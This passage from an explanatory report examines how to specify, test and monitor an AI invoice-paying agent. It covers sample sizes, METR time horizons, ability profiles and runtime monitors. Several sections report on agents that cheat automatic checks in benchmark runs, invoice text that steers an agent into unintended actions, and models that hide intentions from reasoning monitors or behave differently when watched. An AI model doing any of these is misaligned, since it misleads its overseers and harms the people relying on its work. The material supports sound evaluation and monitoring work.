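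Passing all these tests still wouldn't justify full confidence in the whole table. An agent that failed 1% of the time on every combination would be expected to pass all 299 tests on about 51 of them by luck. To limit the chance of even one such lucky pass across the table to 5%, the company would need 988 tests without a failure for each combination, or about a million in total.

If the company only wants to bound the average failure rate, it is enough for the agent to pass 299 tests drawn at random from the real mix of invoices. But these tests are weak evidence about any one group. A group that makes up 10% of invoices will supply about 30 of them, which bounds that group's failure rate at about 10%. A combination that occurs once in 1,024 invoices has about a 75% chance of not appearing in the sample.

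Pooling can support a stronger claim, about every member of a group, when the company has reason to believe that the members fail at about the same rate. The best reason comes from the system's design. For example, if software converts every date to one format before the model reads the invoice, the supplier's date format can't affect the model, so the company can drop that condition and halve the number of combinations. Similar test results also help if each group has enough tests to reveal a difference. Similar appearance is weak evidence because the model's skill can vary across tasks that look alike.

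A weaker assumption saves almost as much work. Suppose every fault appears whenever two particular conditions coincide, such as a faint scan and a new supplier, whatever the other eight conditions are. A balanced selection of 12 combinations can include each pair of settings three times. With 100 tests on each combination, the company runs 1,200 tests and gets 300 for every pair. This design could miss a fault that requires three conditions at once. Engineers may be able to rule out such faults in ordinary software by inspecting the code, but nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model.

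Hardy and colleagues offer some support for spreading tests over varied conditions. Drawing the same total number of tasks from nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. But rankings are easier to stabilize than failure rates, because a condition that makes every agent fail more often leaves their order unchanged even though it makes each agent's measured f wrong.

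### Khlaaf's argument from aviation

Khlaaf argues that evaluating general models without an operational envelope is intractable because they have too many applications, and therefore too many risks. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard assessment exists for "generic" vehicles across all domains. In her view, evaluators can assess one use of a model without first working out how to test it on every conceivable task.

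A general model is difficult to evaluate because testers have no settled list of applications to sample from, each application has its own standard of success and its own harms, and results from one may not hold for another. A large number of applications doesn't by itself make evaluation intractable, because testers can use a sample. If testers could predict performance on a new task from what the task requires, they would need fewer separate assessments.

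The comparison with aviation also shows why separate assessments might not be enough. Regulators don't reassess a certified aircraft design for each of the thousands of routes it can fly. One assessment can cover many routes because speed, altitude, weight and temperature are measurable, and engineers understand how they affect the aircraft. Aviation therefore relies on a justified way to group routes as well as on a narrow claim. Khlaaf's method supplies the narrow claim for an agent, but grouping the agent's uses still needs a justification.

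### One agent with thousands of uses

Assessing each application separately is practical when there are few of them. BNY, a US bank, reports more than 125 live AI use cases on its Eliza platform, according to Hsu and colleagues. Running 299 tests for each of 125 use cases would take 37,375 tests and cost about $187,000 at $5 a test, which a large bank could afford. But BNY also reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on the platform. If each built one agent that needed its own assessment, the bank would need almost 6 million tests, costing about $30 million. If the results were valid for only a month, the bank would have to repeat the tests monthly.

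The number of applications depends on how finely the bank divides them. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in financial services and note that each varies with the customers, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of failure and the jurisdiction. If each of these four factors had only two values, the bank would have 832 versions to assess. It could combine some of them, but it would need the same kind of evidence that justifies grouping invoices.

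A company could assess only the most common applications. Suppose those cover 90% of what users ask, and the agent's failure rate on them is at most 1%. If the agent also attempts the other 10%, its overall failure rate could be as high as 10.9%, because it might fail every unassessed request. The 1% figure is useful only if something sends those requests elsewhere. Separate assessments can therefore work for a general agent, but only for applications that someone has named and assessed, and only when a person or system can recognize requests that belong to them.

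Putting a narrow interface around a general model doesn't remove this requirement. Relins and Birks warn that a bespoke tool can look narrow while retaining the open-ended behaviour of the model inside it. A menu with a single "Pay invoice" button limits what users can request, but text in an invoice could still lead the agent to attempt something else.

### People are general too

People rely on accountants, doctors and lawyers without testing them on every combination of circumstances. For example, nobody publishes an accountant's success rate on partial deliveries from new suppliers. Licences, scope of practice and liability make this more reasonable than relying on an agent without such figures, so demanding them for an agent is less unfair than it may seem.

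A licensing exam tests only a small sample of what an accountant does, but human abilities tend to go together, so someone who can solve the exam problems can probably handle related ones. Many professions also require a period of supervised work. A model's exam score is weaker evidence of broader ability, because its skills can be more uneven and it may have seen similar questions in training. Relins and Birks note that models approach the scores of trained professionals on benchmarks in several fields. But a model that passes an accountancy exam may still fail at a routine task that an accountant would find easy. A new version can also replace the model that took the exam, and the old score may not reflect the new version's abilities.

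Scope of practice limits what a licence holder may do, much as an ODD limits what an agent may do. A nurse may be allowed to give a medicine but not to prescribe it. These boundaries are often vague, and licensing depends on professionals noticing when a case is beyond their competence and referring it to someone else. A company can instruct an agent to do the same, but it would need evidence that the agent follows the instruction.

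Liability gives professionals a reason to be careful and gives their clients a way to recover losses. An accountant who makes a negligent payment can be sued, lose a licence or pay more for insurance. An agent has no money or licence to lose, so a person or an organization has to be responsible, such as the company that installed it or the provider that built it. That can compensate the supplier and motivate the company to supervise the agent, but it doesn't make the agent stop when it is uncertain. Relins and Birks add that responsibility was easier to assign when a system produced a single score for a person to act on. When a general-purpose model also does the analysis, it is harder to say where the person's judgement began.

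Errors are also more correlated across copies of an agent than across people. A thousand accountants have different habits, so their errors partly average out, but a thousand copies of one agent may all misread the same new invoice template on the same morning. On the other hand, a company can run an agent on 299 test invoices overnight and record every action, which it couldn't reasonably do with an accountant. This makes agents easier to test than people in some ways, though the results may generalize less well.

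An ordinary accounts clerk is a closer comparison, because clerks usually have no licence. The company relies on the clerk because it can check references, supervise the first months of work, cap the payments the clerk may approve and require a second signature above the cap. Most of these measures limit the cost of a mistake without specifying how often the clerk makes one. A company could apply similar limits to an agent.

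### Claiming only a ceiling

Hsu and colleagues consider platforms on which employees build their own agents. They call such a platform's domain "open by construction", because its tools vary from session to session and employees keep adding and changing agents. A single Agent Reliability Profile for the whole platform would be too broad to be useful, so they propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which states only an upper limit on what any agent on the platform can do.

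The ceiling has three parts. No session may exceed a stated level of autonomy without passing a stated gate. The software must make actions outside a stated set unavailable, so that a policy against them isn't the only protection. No session may reach data outside its authorized context. The platform also keeps an unalterable record of what each session could do, so auditors can check the claim afterwards.

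This claim avoids several of the obstacles because it concerns the software around the model. If the platform provides no way to move money, the agent can't move it, however a user words the request and however good the model is at accounting. The tasks don't have to be listed in advance as long as the possible actions are. This is why Hsu and colleagues require a closed, versioned registry of tools, even though agents may select from it at run time.

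The claim is also demanding, since a single session that exceeds the ceiling falsifies it. Sampling can't rule out such a session. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen sessions all stayed under the ceiling, one in a thousand might still exceed it, or about ten a day on a platform that runs 10,000 sessions a day. Hsu and colleagues therefore base the assurance on the platform's design and use adversarial testing to look for counterexamples. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how to do such testing on large numbers of agents. A platform defect would also affect every agent on the platform, so each hosted agent's Profile becomes void if the platform's does.

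The Baseline Profile "attests to containment only" and does not cover the quality of an agent's work. In the decision rule for checking payments, it can limit the loss L but provides no value for p. If the company knows nothing about p, it must allow for the agent always being wrong, and the rule reduces to L < c. If each check costs 5 dollars, the company could leave an action unchecked only if the most it could lose was less than 5 dollars. A ceiling of 5,000 dollars on each payment would prevent a catastrophe, but clerks would still have to check almost every invoice.

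To reduce the checking, the company needs a tested Profile for the invoice agent itself. Hsu and colleagues expect platforms to generate the first version of each hosted agent's Profile largely automatically from configuration records. This Level 1 version includes no tests, so a bank could have thousands of Profiles without knowing p for any of its agents.

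## Specifying capability by task difficulty instead of by domain

A bank with thousands of agents could avoid most of this testing if it could predict an agent's success from a task's demands, as aviation engineers can for a new route. With a suitable measure of difficulty for office work, testers could run an agent on tasks of known difficulty and estimate how it would do on a new task. The specification might read "succeeds at rate p or better on tasks up to difficulty d", and it would not need to list document types, suppliers or currencies.

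### From human time to a success rate

The best-known measure of difficulty is the time a skilled person needs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. This is the time a person would need, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they can do.

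METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results.

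The curve predicts success from the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Each doubling of length therefore counts as an equal step, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives 80%.

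The time human experts take to complete a task is a crude but informative measure of its difficulty. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### Reading the curve at 99%

METR's figures from May 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and the 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.845, and the curve gives these lengths:

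| Success rate | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 97.5% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 16 seconds |

METR published only the 50% and 80% figures. The others are extrapolations, so nobody has measured whether Mythos Preview succeeds on 99% of four-minute tasks. But they show that a long 50% horizon implies little about high reliability. On this curve, a model that completes half of 16-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks about 230 times shorter. The invoice company needs a success rate above 97.5% before it can stop checking, so the 16-hour 50% horizon is of little use to it.

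METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Such tasks are harder to design and to time reliably. A few faulty tasks would also distort the result. If a scoring mistake made one task in a hundred impossible, a flawless agent would score 99%.

Small changes to the published figures also move the 99% point a long way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours, which puts the 99% point at almost 10 minutes instead of 4. If the 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes but the 50% horizon is 32 hours, which the lower bound allows, the 99% point falls to about 50 seconds, because the longer 50% horizon flattens the curve.

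Two other Anthropic models illustrate the same problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, the 50% horizon rose from about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 to 70 minutes. Extending both curves to 99% gives a horizon of 46 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 19 seconds for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may be less reliable on very short tasks, but uncertainty in the fitted curves is a more likely explanation. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow much the same upward trend as the others.

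The curve's shape is also doubtful in this region. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. For Mythos Preview, METR's form of curve implies that the error rate falls from about 5% on 30-minute tasks to 0.5% on 2-minute ones. If Fithian is right, most of that improvement may not exist, and a company that split half-hour jobs into short pieces, expecting each piece to be nearly free of errors, could see more errors than it planned for.

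Even a correct curve for METR's tasks could mislead the invoice company. Suppose a clerk needs 4 minutes for a routine invoice and 12 minutes for one that merges two orders. The Mythos Preview curve would predict success rates of 99% and 97.6%, so the company would stop checking either kind. But in the running example, the agent gets half of the merged invoices wrong. They take a clerk only 8 minutes longer, which doesn't reflect how much harder they are for the agent.

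### When length is a poor guide

In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the agent cheated, meaning that it passed the automatic check without doing the task as intended. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

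Cheating has to count as failure for anyone who wants to rely on the agent. If the invoice agent marks an invoice as paid without sending the money, the supplier still hasn't been paid. But this scoring rule helps only if someone catches the cheating. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review.

Long tasks are also scarce. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't to bracket its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

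With so few informative tasks, the choice of tasks and statistical method matters more. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported that a larger suite and new testing software had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A time horizon therefore depends on the mix of tasks used to measure it, much as a failure rate depends on the mix of invoices.

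METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences: software scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since performance on these tasks is still evidence about similar software work. But it is weaker evidence about work such as paying invoices, where mistakes have consequences.

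Data from real work suggest that the kind of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length therefore cost 11 percentage points. The differences between kinds of work were much larger:

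| Kind of task | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

OpenAI's breakdown doesn't hold task length constant, so some of this spread may also come from length. Even so, a user who knew only how long a task would take would miss a great deal.

Naam argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows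 the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three to four times as long as Naam's. The company would also have to know whether the task times in the specification were for newcomers or experts.

METR tried to fill some of these gaps in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models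 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can help METR bracket stronger models, but length still isn't a good measure of how much judgement a task takes.

### Rating tasks on several scales

In METR's tests on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are similar in length, so something else about them must largely determine the outcome. If testers could identify it beforehand, they could predict a high success rate for some tasks and a low one for others, instead of 50% for all of them.

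José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues try to specify a model's capability by task difficulty, using a method called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). Assessors rate how much each test item demands of several general abilities, and the model's results at each level give a profile of its abilities. Assessors can then rate a new item in the same way and compare its ratings with the profile to predict whether the model will succeed.

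The idea resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams. In its simplest form, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. METR's curve is a version with one ability, in which the logarithm of human time serves as difficulty. With several abilities, one simple model gives each its own curve,

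s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ_k − d_k))),

where θ_k is the agent's level of ability k, d_k is how much of it the task demands, and a sets the steepness. If the task needs every ability, and they fail independently, the chance of success is the product of the s_k. This is an illustration of the reasoning, and assessors may fit more complicated models to real results.

Suppose assessors rate invoices from 0 to 5 on two scales, searching through documents and reasoning about quantities. The agent's levels are 4 for search and 3 for quantities, and a is 2.5. An ordinary invoice demands level 1 on both scales, so the agent's predicted success rate is about 99%. An invoice that merges two orders demands level 2 for search and level 3 for quantities, because the agent has to work out which amounts belong to which order. The agent's predicted success rate on that invoice is about 50%.

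These predictions match the rates in the running example, and human time didn't distinguish the two kinds nearly as well. The company could also apply the profile to an invoice it had never tested, such as one that combines a refund with a new delivery, and would only have to rate that invoice's demands.

### The framework for the Joint Research Centre

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly by their ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to measure this ability in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), a study written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

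Burden and colleagues start with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from theories of human intelligence. To reduce the work for assessors, they narrow these to four broad areas:

- attention and search;
- comprehension and compositional expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They call these areas "cognitive domains", but the areas are kinds of ability, unlike the operating conditions in an ODD. For each area, they recommend using ADeLe to find the model's level and comparing that level with human performance. They then combine the levels into one measure of generality.

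The choice of average affects the result. If a model's levels are 4, 4, 4 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 3.25, but the geometric mean is about 2.8 and the harmonic mean is about 2.3, because both penalize the weak area more heavily. Burden and colleagues show how such choices change which models count as general-purpose, but they don't prescribe an average or a threshold, and they expect regulators to revise both over time.

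A single measure makes sense for the Act because regulators have to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The invoice company has a different decision to make, and it needs the separate levels. If reconciling orders depends on the area where the model scores 1, high scores elsewhere won't prevent mistakes, whichever average the company uses. The company also needs those levels for the agent it has installed. Burden and colleagues recognize that the tools and interfaces around a model affect its capabilities, but they leave open how far an assessment should include them.

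Extending such a profile to agents also means measuring more than ability. A test of how well an agent reconciles accounts might not reveal whether it obeys instructions hidden in an invoice. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile that includes how well an agent's confidence matches its accuracy, how easily people can sway it, and how properly it uses tools. The proposal is mainly conceptual. It makes the profile "domain-bounded" and ties it to a version of the agent, so it keeps the domain boundary that a general profile might seem to replace.

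### Does a profile remove the need for a domain?

A profile could reduce the number of tests. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions required 306,176 tests. If a single scale with five levels captured everything that affected success, the company could run the same 299 tests at each level, or 1,495 in all.

But success probably depends on several abilities. Four scales with five levels each produce 625 combinations, and testing them all to the same standard would take 186,875 tests. A profile avoids most of these tests by assuming that success changes smoothly with demand, so that results at some levels predict results at others. Fithian's flat stretch gives reason to doubt that assumption, and an error that matters little when predicting 50% success can matter a great deal when predicting 99%.

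Testers can check the assumption by predicting results that they didn't use to fit the profile. They should hold back whole kinds of task as well as a random sample of invoices, because the random sample will resemble the rest and the profile is supposed to predict success on new kinds. They should also compare predicted rates with actual rates, because a profile can rank tasks correctly and still get the rates wrong. For example, a profile that predicts 90% for ordinary invoices and 40% for merged ones ranks the two correctly, but the actual rate for ordinary invoices is 99%, and a company that believed the 90% would check every ordinary invoice.

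The ratings are another source of error. In the example with two scales, if an assessor glances at a merged invoice and rates its demand for quantitative reasoning at 2 instead of 3, the predicted success rate rises from about 50% to 92%. Two assessors could also disagree about the level, as two clerks did about which invoices were ordinary, and the same precautions would help.

An agent's task can become harder after the agent starts it. An invoice may look routine until the agent opens the purchase order and finds a delivery split into three parts. A difficulty rating based on the invoice alone would be too low. Assessors can rate an exam question in full before anyone answers it, but some of the demands on an agent depend on what its tools return and what it decides to do next.

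Some limits don't depend on difficulty. Changing a supplier's bank details may take a clerk one minute and very little reasoning, but the company prohibits the agent from doing it because a mistake could be expensive. A demand rating doesn't include the loss L or the agent's authorized scope.

So an agent with a profile still needs a domain, but the domain is now made up of tasks whose demands someone can rate in advance, whose ratings are far enough below the agent's abilities, and which belong to a kind of work where the predictions have proved accurate. In the example, when the search is easy, the agent's level in quantitative reasoning has to exceed the demand by about 1.5 for it to succeed 97.5% of the time. Its level is 3, so it could handle invoices at level 1 without checks, but not those at level 2.

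A boundary based on task difficulty could still be better than a list of document types, because it can include an easy invoice in an unfamiliar format and exclude a hard one that looks ordinary. The company would keep its written limits on payments, tools, inputs and permissions, and use demand ratings to sort the invoices within those limits. Until it has checked the ratings against its own agent's results, it should use them only to choose which invoices to test, and use measured failure rates to decide which payments go unchecked.

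## Monitoring whether the agent is inside its domain

When the next invoice arrives, the runtime monitor M in the capability specification has to determine whether the tested success rate applies to it. The specified rate applies only while M is working.

A monitor can check whether an invoice is inside the domain and whether the agent still performs as well as specified. These checks can give different results. An agent limited to domestic suppliers has left its domain when it pays a foreign one, even if the payment is correct. If the provider changes the model under the same name, the agent can start misreading totals on routine invoices, and a monitor that checks only whether invoices are inside the domain would miss these errors.

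A monitor can answer the first question for a single invoice before it is paid. The second question is about a rate, so answering it requires many invoices with known outcomes, and some errors always occur before that evidence is available.

### What makes monitoring feasible

Monitoring works only if four conditions hold. The monitor must be able to observe whatever determines whether the agent is inside its domain, which matters mainly for checking the domain. The true outcome must become known soon enough to be useful, which matters mainly for checking performance. For both checks, the alarm must come before irreversible harm, and a person or program must act on it.

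*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulties with all of these. The paper comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. It draws on three workshops the center held in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It records what practitioners find hard but contains no measurements of how often monitoring fails.

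The third condition is about time. An alarm prevents harm only if

T_detect + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm,

where the terms on the left are the times it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent, and T_harm is the time until the harm becomes irreversible. If a bank transfer settles in seconds, a clerk who responds in ten minutes is too late. The company could check the invoice before payment, or lengthen T_harm by holding every payment until the next morning, which would give clerks hours to respond but pay suppliers a day later.

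### How much a monitor can miss

In the running example, checking only the 100 unusual invoices out of 1,000 cost 2,300 dollars, but that assumed perfect sorting. An unusual invoice that gets past the monitor brings an expected loss of 100 dollars instead of a 5-dollar check, so it adds 95 dollars. An ordinary invoice that the monitor flags adds a 5-dollar check but prevents an expected loss of 2 dollars, so it adds 3. If the monitor misses a share x of the unusual invoices and flags a share y of the ordinary ones, the total cost is

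2,300 + 9,500x + 2,700y.

Even with no false alarms, using a monitor that misses more than about 28% of the unusual invoices costs more than the 5,000 dollars needed to check every invoice. If the monitor catches 80% of the unusual invoices and flags 5% of the ordinary ones, the cost is 4,335 dollars. This saves 665 dollars, only about a quarter of what perfect sorting would save.

This monitor raises 125 alarms, of which 80, or 64%, are correct. If only 1% of invoices were unusual, the same monitor would raise about 58 alarms per 1,000 invoices, and about 14% would be correct. The monitor would be as good as before, but there would be fewer unusual invoices to find. The alarms would still be worth investigating, because the expected loss on a flagged invoice would be nearly $16 and a check costs $5. A check is worth its cost here whenever the alarm has more than about a 3% chance of being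 correct.

A monitor also tightens the worst-case bound on the failure rate, which assumes that the agent fails on every case outside the tested domain. If 5% of cases are outside the domain and the agent fails on 1% of those inside it, the bound is 5.95%. If the monitor flags 80% of the outside cases and 5% of the inside cases, only about 1.1% of the unflagged cases are outside. The bound for unflagged cases is then about 2.1%, provided the flagged inside cases are no easier than the other inside cases. This is below the 2.5% at which the company can stop checking.

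The company has to measure x before it can rely on such figures. If nine unusual test invoices were all caught, that would show with 95% confidence that x is below 28%. It is much harder to know whether those nine resemble next year's unusual invoices.

### Rules on records

The most dependable monitors apply explicit rules to conditions that software can check, such as a payment's amount, its currency and the supplier's bank account. The software can screen every payment and block any that breaks a rule.

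But suppose only 60 of the 100 unusual invoices break a rule. Rules alone would then miss the other 40, and the cost would be 6,100 dollars, more than checking every invoice. The company would need another way to find most of those 40.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can establish that an agent is acting safely, because the necessary information arrives in stages. Software can check the user's authority before the agent reads anything, but it can check the state of the world only after the agent has read it, and the action only as the agent carries it out. For the invoice agent, a check when the invoice arrives can't reveal that the purchase order covers a delivery in three parts, or that the agent will later enter the wrong account number. So the rules have to run again before each consequential tool call.

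Several systems that Bensalem and colleagues review work in roughly this way. AgentSpec, a small language for writing runtime rules, prevented unsafe executions by coding agents in over 90% of cases. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of events, and agents using it complied perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks. For invoices, such a rule might require the agent to read the delivery record before it releases a payment. Perfect compliance is possible because the software controls which actions the agent can take, but it doesn't show how the agent behaves in cases for which nobody wrote a rule.

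Another system, Pro2Guard, learns from past runs how an agent moves from one state to another, and uses this to estimate the risk that the agent will break a rule. It could raise an alarm before that happens, though its estimates depend on future runs resembling past ones.

Rules also need current records. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe had trouble keeping logs across distributed infrastructure. If the legal department puts a hold on a supplier at ten o'clock but the monitor reads the previous night's copy of the supplier file, the rule will pass an invoice it should block. Some activity may never reach the monitor, since employees who have approved AI tools sometimes use personal accounts instead.

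### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For the 40 unusual invoices that break no rule, the company could try statistical detection. One method uses a model to turn each invoice into a list of numbers, then measures the distance between a new invoice and its nearest neighbours among the tested ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the invoice. The company can build this detector from ordinary invoices alone, which helps because unusual ones are scarce.

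However, an unfamiliar input may still be inside the domain. An invoice may look strange because an approved supplier changed its logo, yet still meet every condition. An invoice for 5,001 dollars from a regular supplier may look almost identical to last month's but exceed the company's limit. Bensalem and colleagues likewise note that detectors that compare inputs with a model's training data can identify departures from that data but don't determine whether the system is inside its ODD. The company can't inspect most of the language model's training data, so it should at least compare new invoices with the ones it tested.

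Learning from ordinary cases also cannot guarantee that a detector will catch unusual ones. Every useful detector lets some invoices through, and next year's unusual invoices might all look like those. The detector would then miss them all, however few ordinary invoices it flagged.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied when a detector can learn to recognize inputs from outside a domain. They call detection learnable for a class of distributions if a learning method approaches the best achievable performance on every distribution in the class as the number of examples from inside the domain grows. They proved that this is impossible when the class is unrestricted. It can also be impossible when the same input could come from inside or outside. Learning becomes possible under narrower assumptions, for instance when there is no such overlap,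 the set of possible inputs is finite and the detector is flexible enough.

An invoice outside the domain can look identical to one inside it, as may happen when one supplier has an unrecorded dispute and another has none. Recording disputes would help tell them apart, but a better detector of strange invoices would not. The impossibility results don't rule out useful detectors, because the company doesn't need one that works against every conceivable distribution. It can list the kinds of unusual invoice it expects, test the detector on each, and limit its claims about the detector to those kinds.

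If the detector catches half of the 40 remaining invoices and flags 5% of the ordinary ones, the rules and the detector together catch 80%. This combined monitor brought the cost to 4,335 dollars.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

Another approach is to let the agent act only when its confidence is above a threshold and to refer all other cases to a clerk. Statisticians call this selective prediction. Coverage is the share of cases on which the agent acts, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces selective risk if confidence is a good guide to correctness.

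The company can test the threshold the same way it tests the agent. If it fixes the threshold in advance, the usual 299 error-free test invoices above the threshold bound the error rate there at 1%. If it tries ten thresholds and keeps whichever looks best, it has ten chances of a lucky result. A simple correction raises the requirement to 528 error-free invoices above the chosen threshold.

Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee, and it works with almost any score. To use it to flag strange invoices, the company gives each of n ordinary invoices a strangeness score and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. It flags a new invoice if its score is higher than the one in position

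k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the false-alarm rate the company will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 invoices and an α of 5%, k is 95. If the new invoice is ordinary too, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the 95th.

That argument assumes exchangeability, which means every order of the 100 invoices is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption. It fails if a supplier introduces a new template after the company sets the threshold, or if a fraudster learns which invoices get through. The steps of one agent run are not exchangeable either, because each step depends on the ones before it. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating guarantees from such dependent records as an open problem.

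Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee limits y but not x. If the software gave every invoice a random score, it would still flag 5% of ordinary invoices, as promised, but it would miss 95% of the unusual ones. The company could instead set the threshold using 99 past invoices of a known unusual kind, so that the software misses at most 20% of similar invoices in future. This would limit x, but only for that kind of invoice.

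The guarantee is also an average. A supplier that sends 5% of the invoices could have all of them flagged while other suppliers have none flagged. With only 99 invoices to set the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 3% or 7%.

Conformal prediction can instead produce a set of actions that contains the right one at least 95% of the time. The agent could act when the set contains a single action, such as "pay", and refer the invoice when it contains more. But the 95% applies to all invoices together, including those the agent refers. If the agent acts on 80% of invoices and all the sets that miss the right action fall among them, its error rate on those can reach 6.25%. In general, the error rate when the agent acts can be as high as α, the allowed share of sets that miss the right action, divided by the share of invoices it acts on. To keep that error rate to 2.5% while the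 agent acts on 80% of invoices, the company would need an α of 2%.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can read the invoice, the records and the agent's proposed action, and flag anything that seems wrong. It can check conditions that are hard to write as explicit rules, such as whether an invoice is an ordinary request for payment. It helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the rest of the monitor.

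Suppose the second model flags another 5% of the ordinary invoices. If it catches half of the 20 unusual invoices that the rules and the detector miss, the cost falls from 4,335 to 3,520 dollars. If it misses all 20 as well, the cost rises to 4,470 dollars. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model. A reviewer built on the agent's own model could well misread the same line of an invoice, and an instruction hidden in that invoice could mislead both. The company should therefore measure what the second model adds to the existing checks, because a high detection rate may come from invoices that the rules already catch.

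Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI combines several layers of monitoring. Probes check a model's internal activity for patterns, and reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. A check that uses few resources can therefore screen everything, with the more demanding checks saved for suspicious cases, but a case the first layer misses may never reach the others.

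Reviewers that read an agent's written reasoning can also be misled by it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research by Anthropic and others has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's motivations or goals. OpenAI told the magazine that it had designed its training to minimize the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Rao and colleagues also cite concerns that a system may behave differently when it can tell that someone is monitoring it. For the invoice agent, the safest evidence is the payment call itself, since its account number determines where the money goes, whatever reason the agent gives.

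### People as monitors
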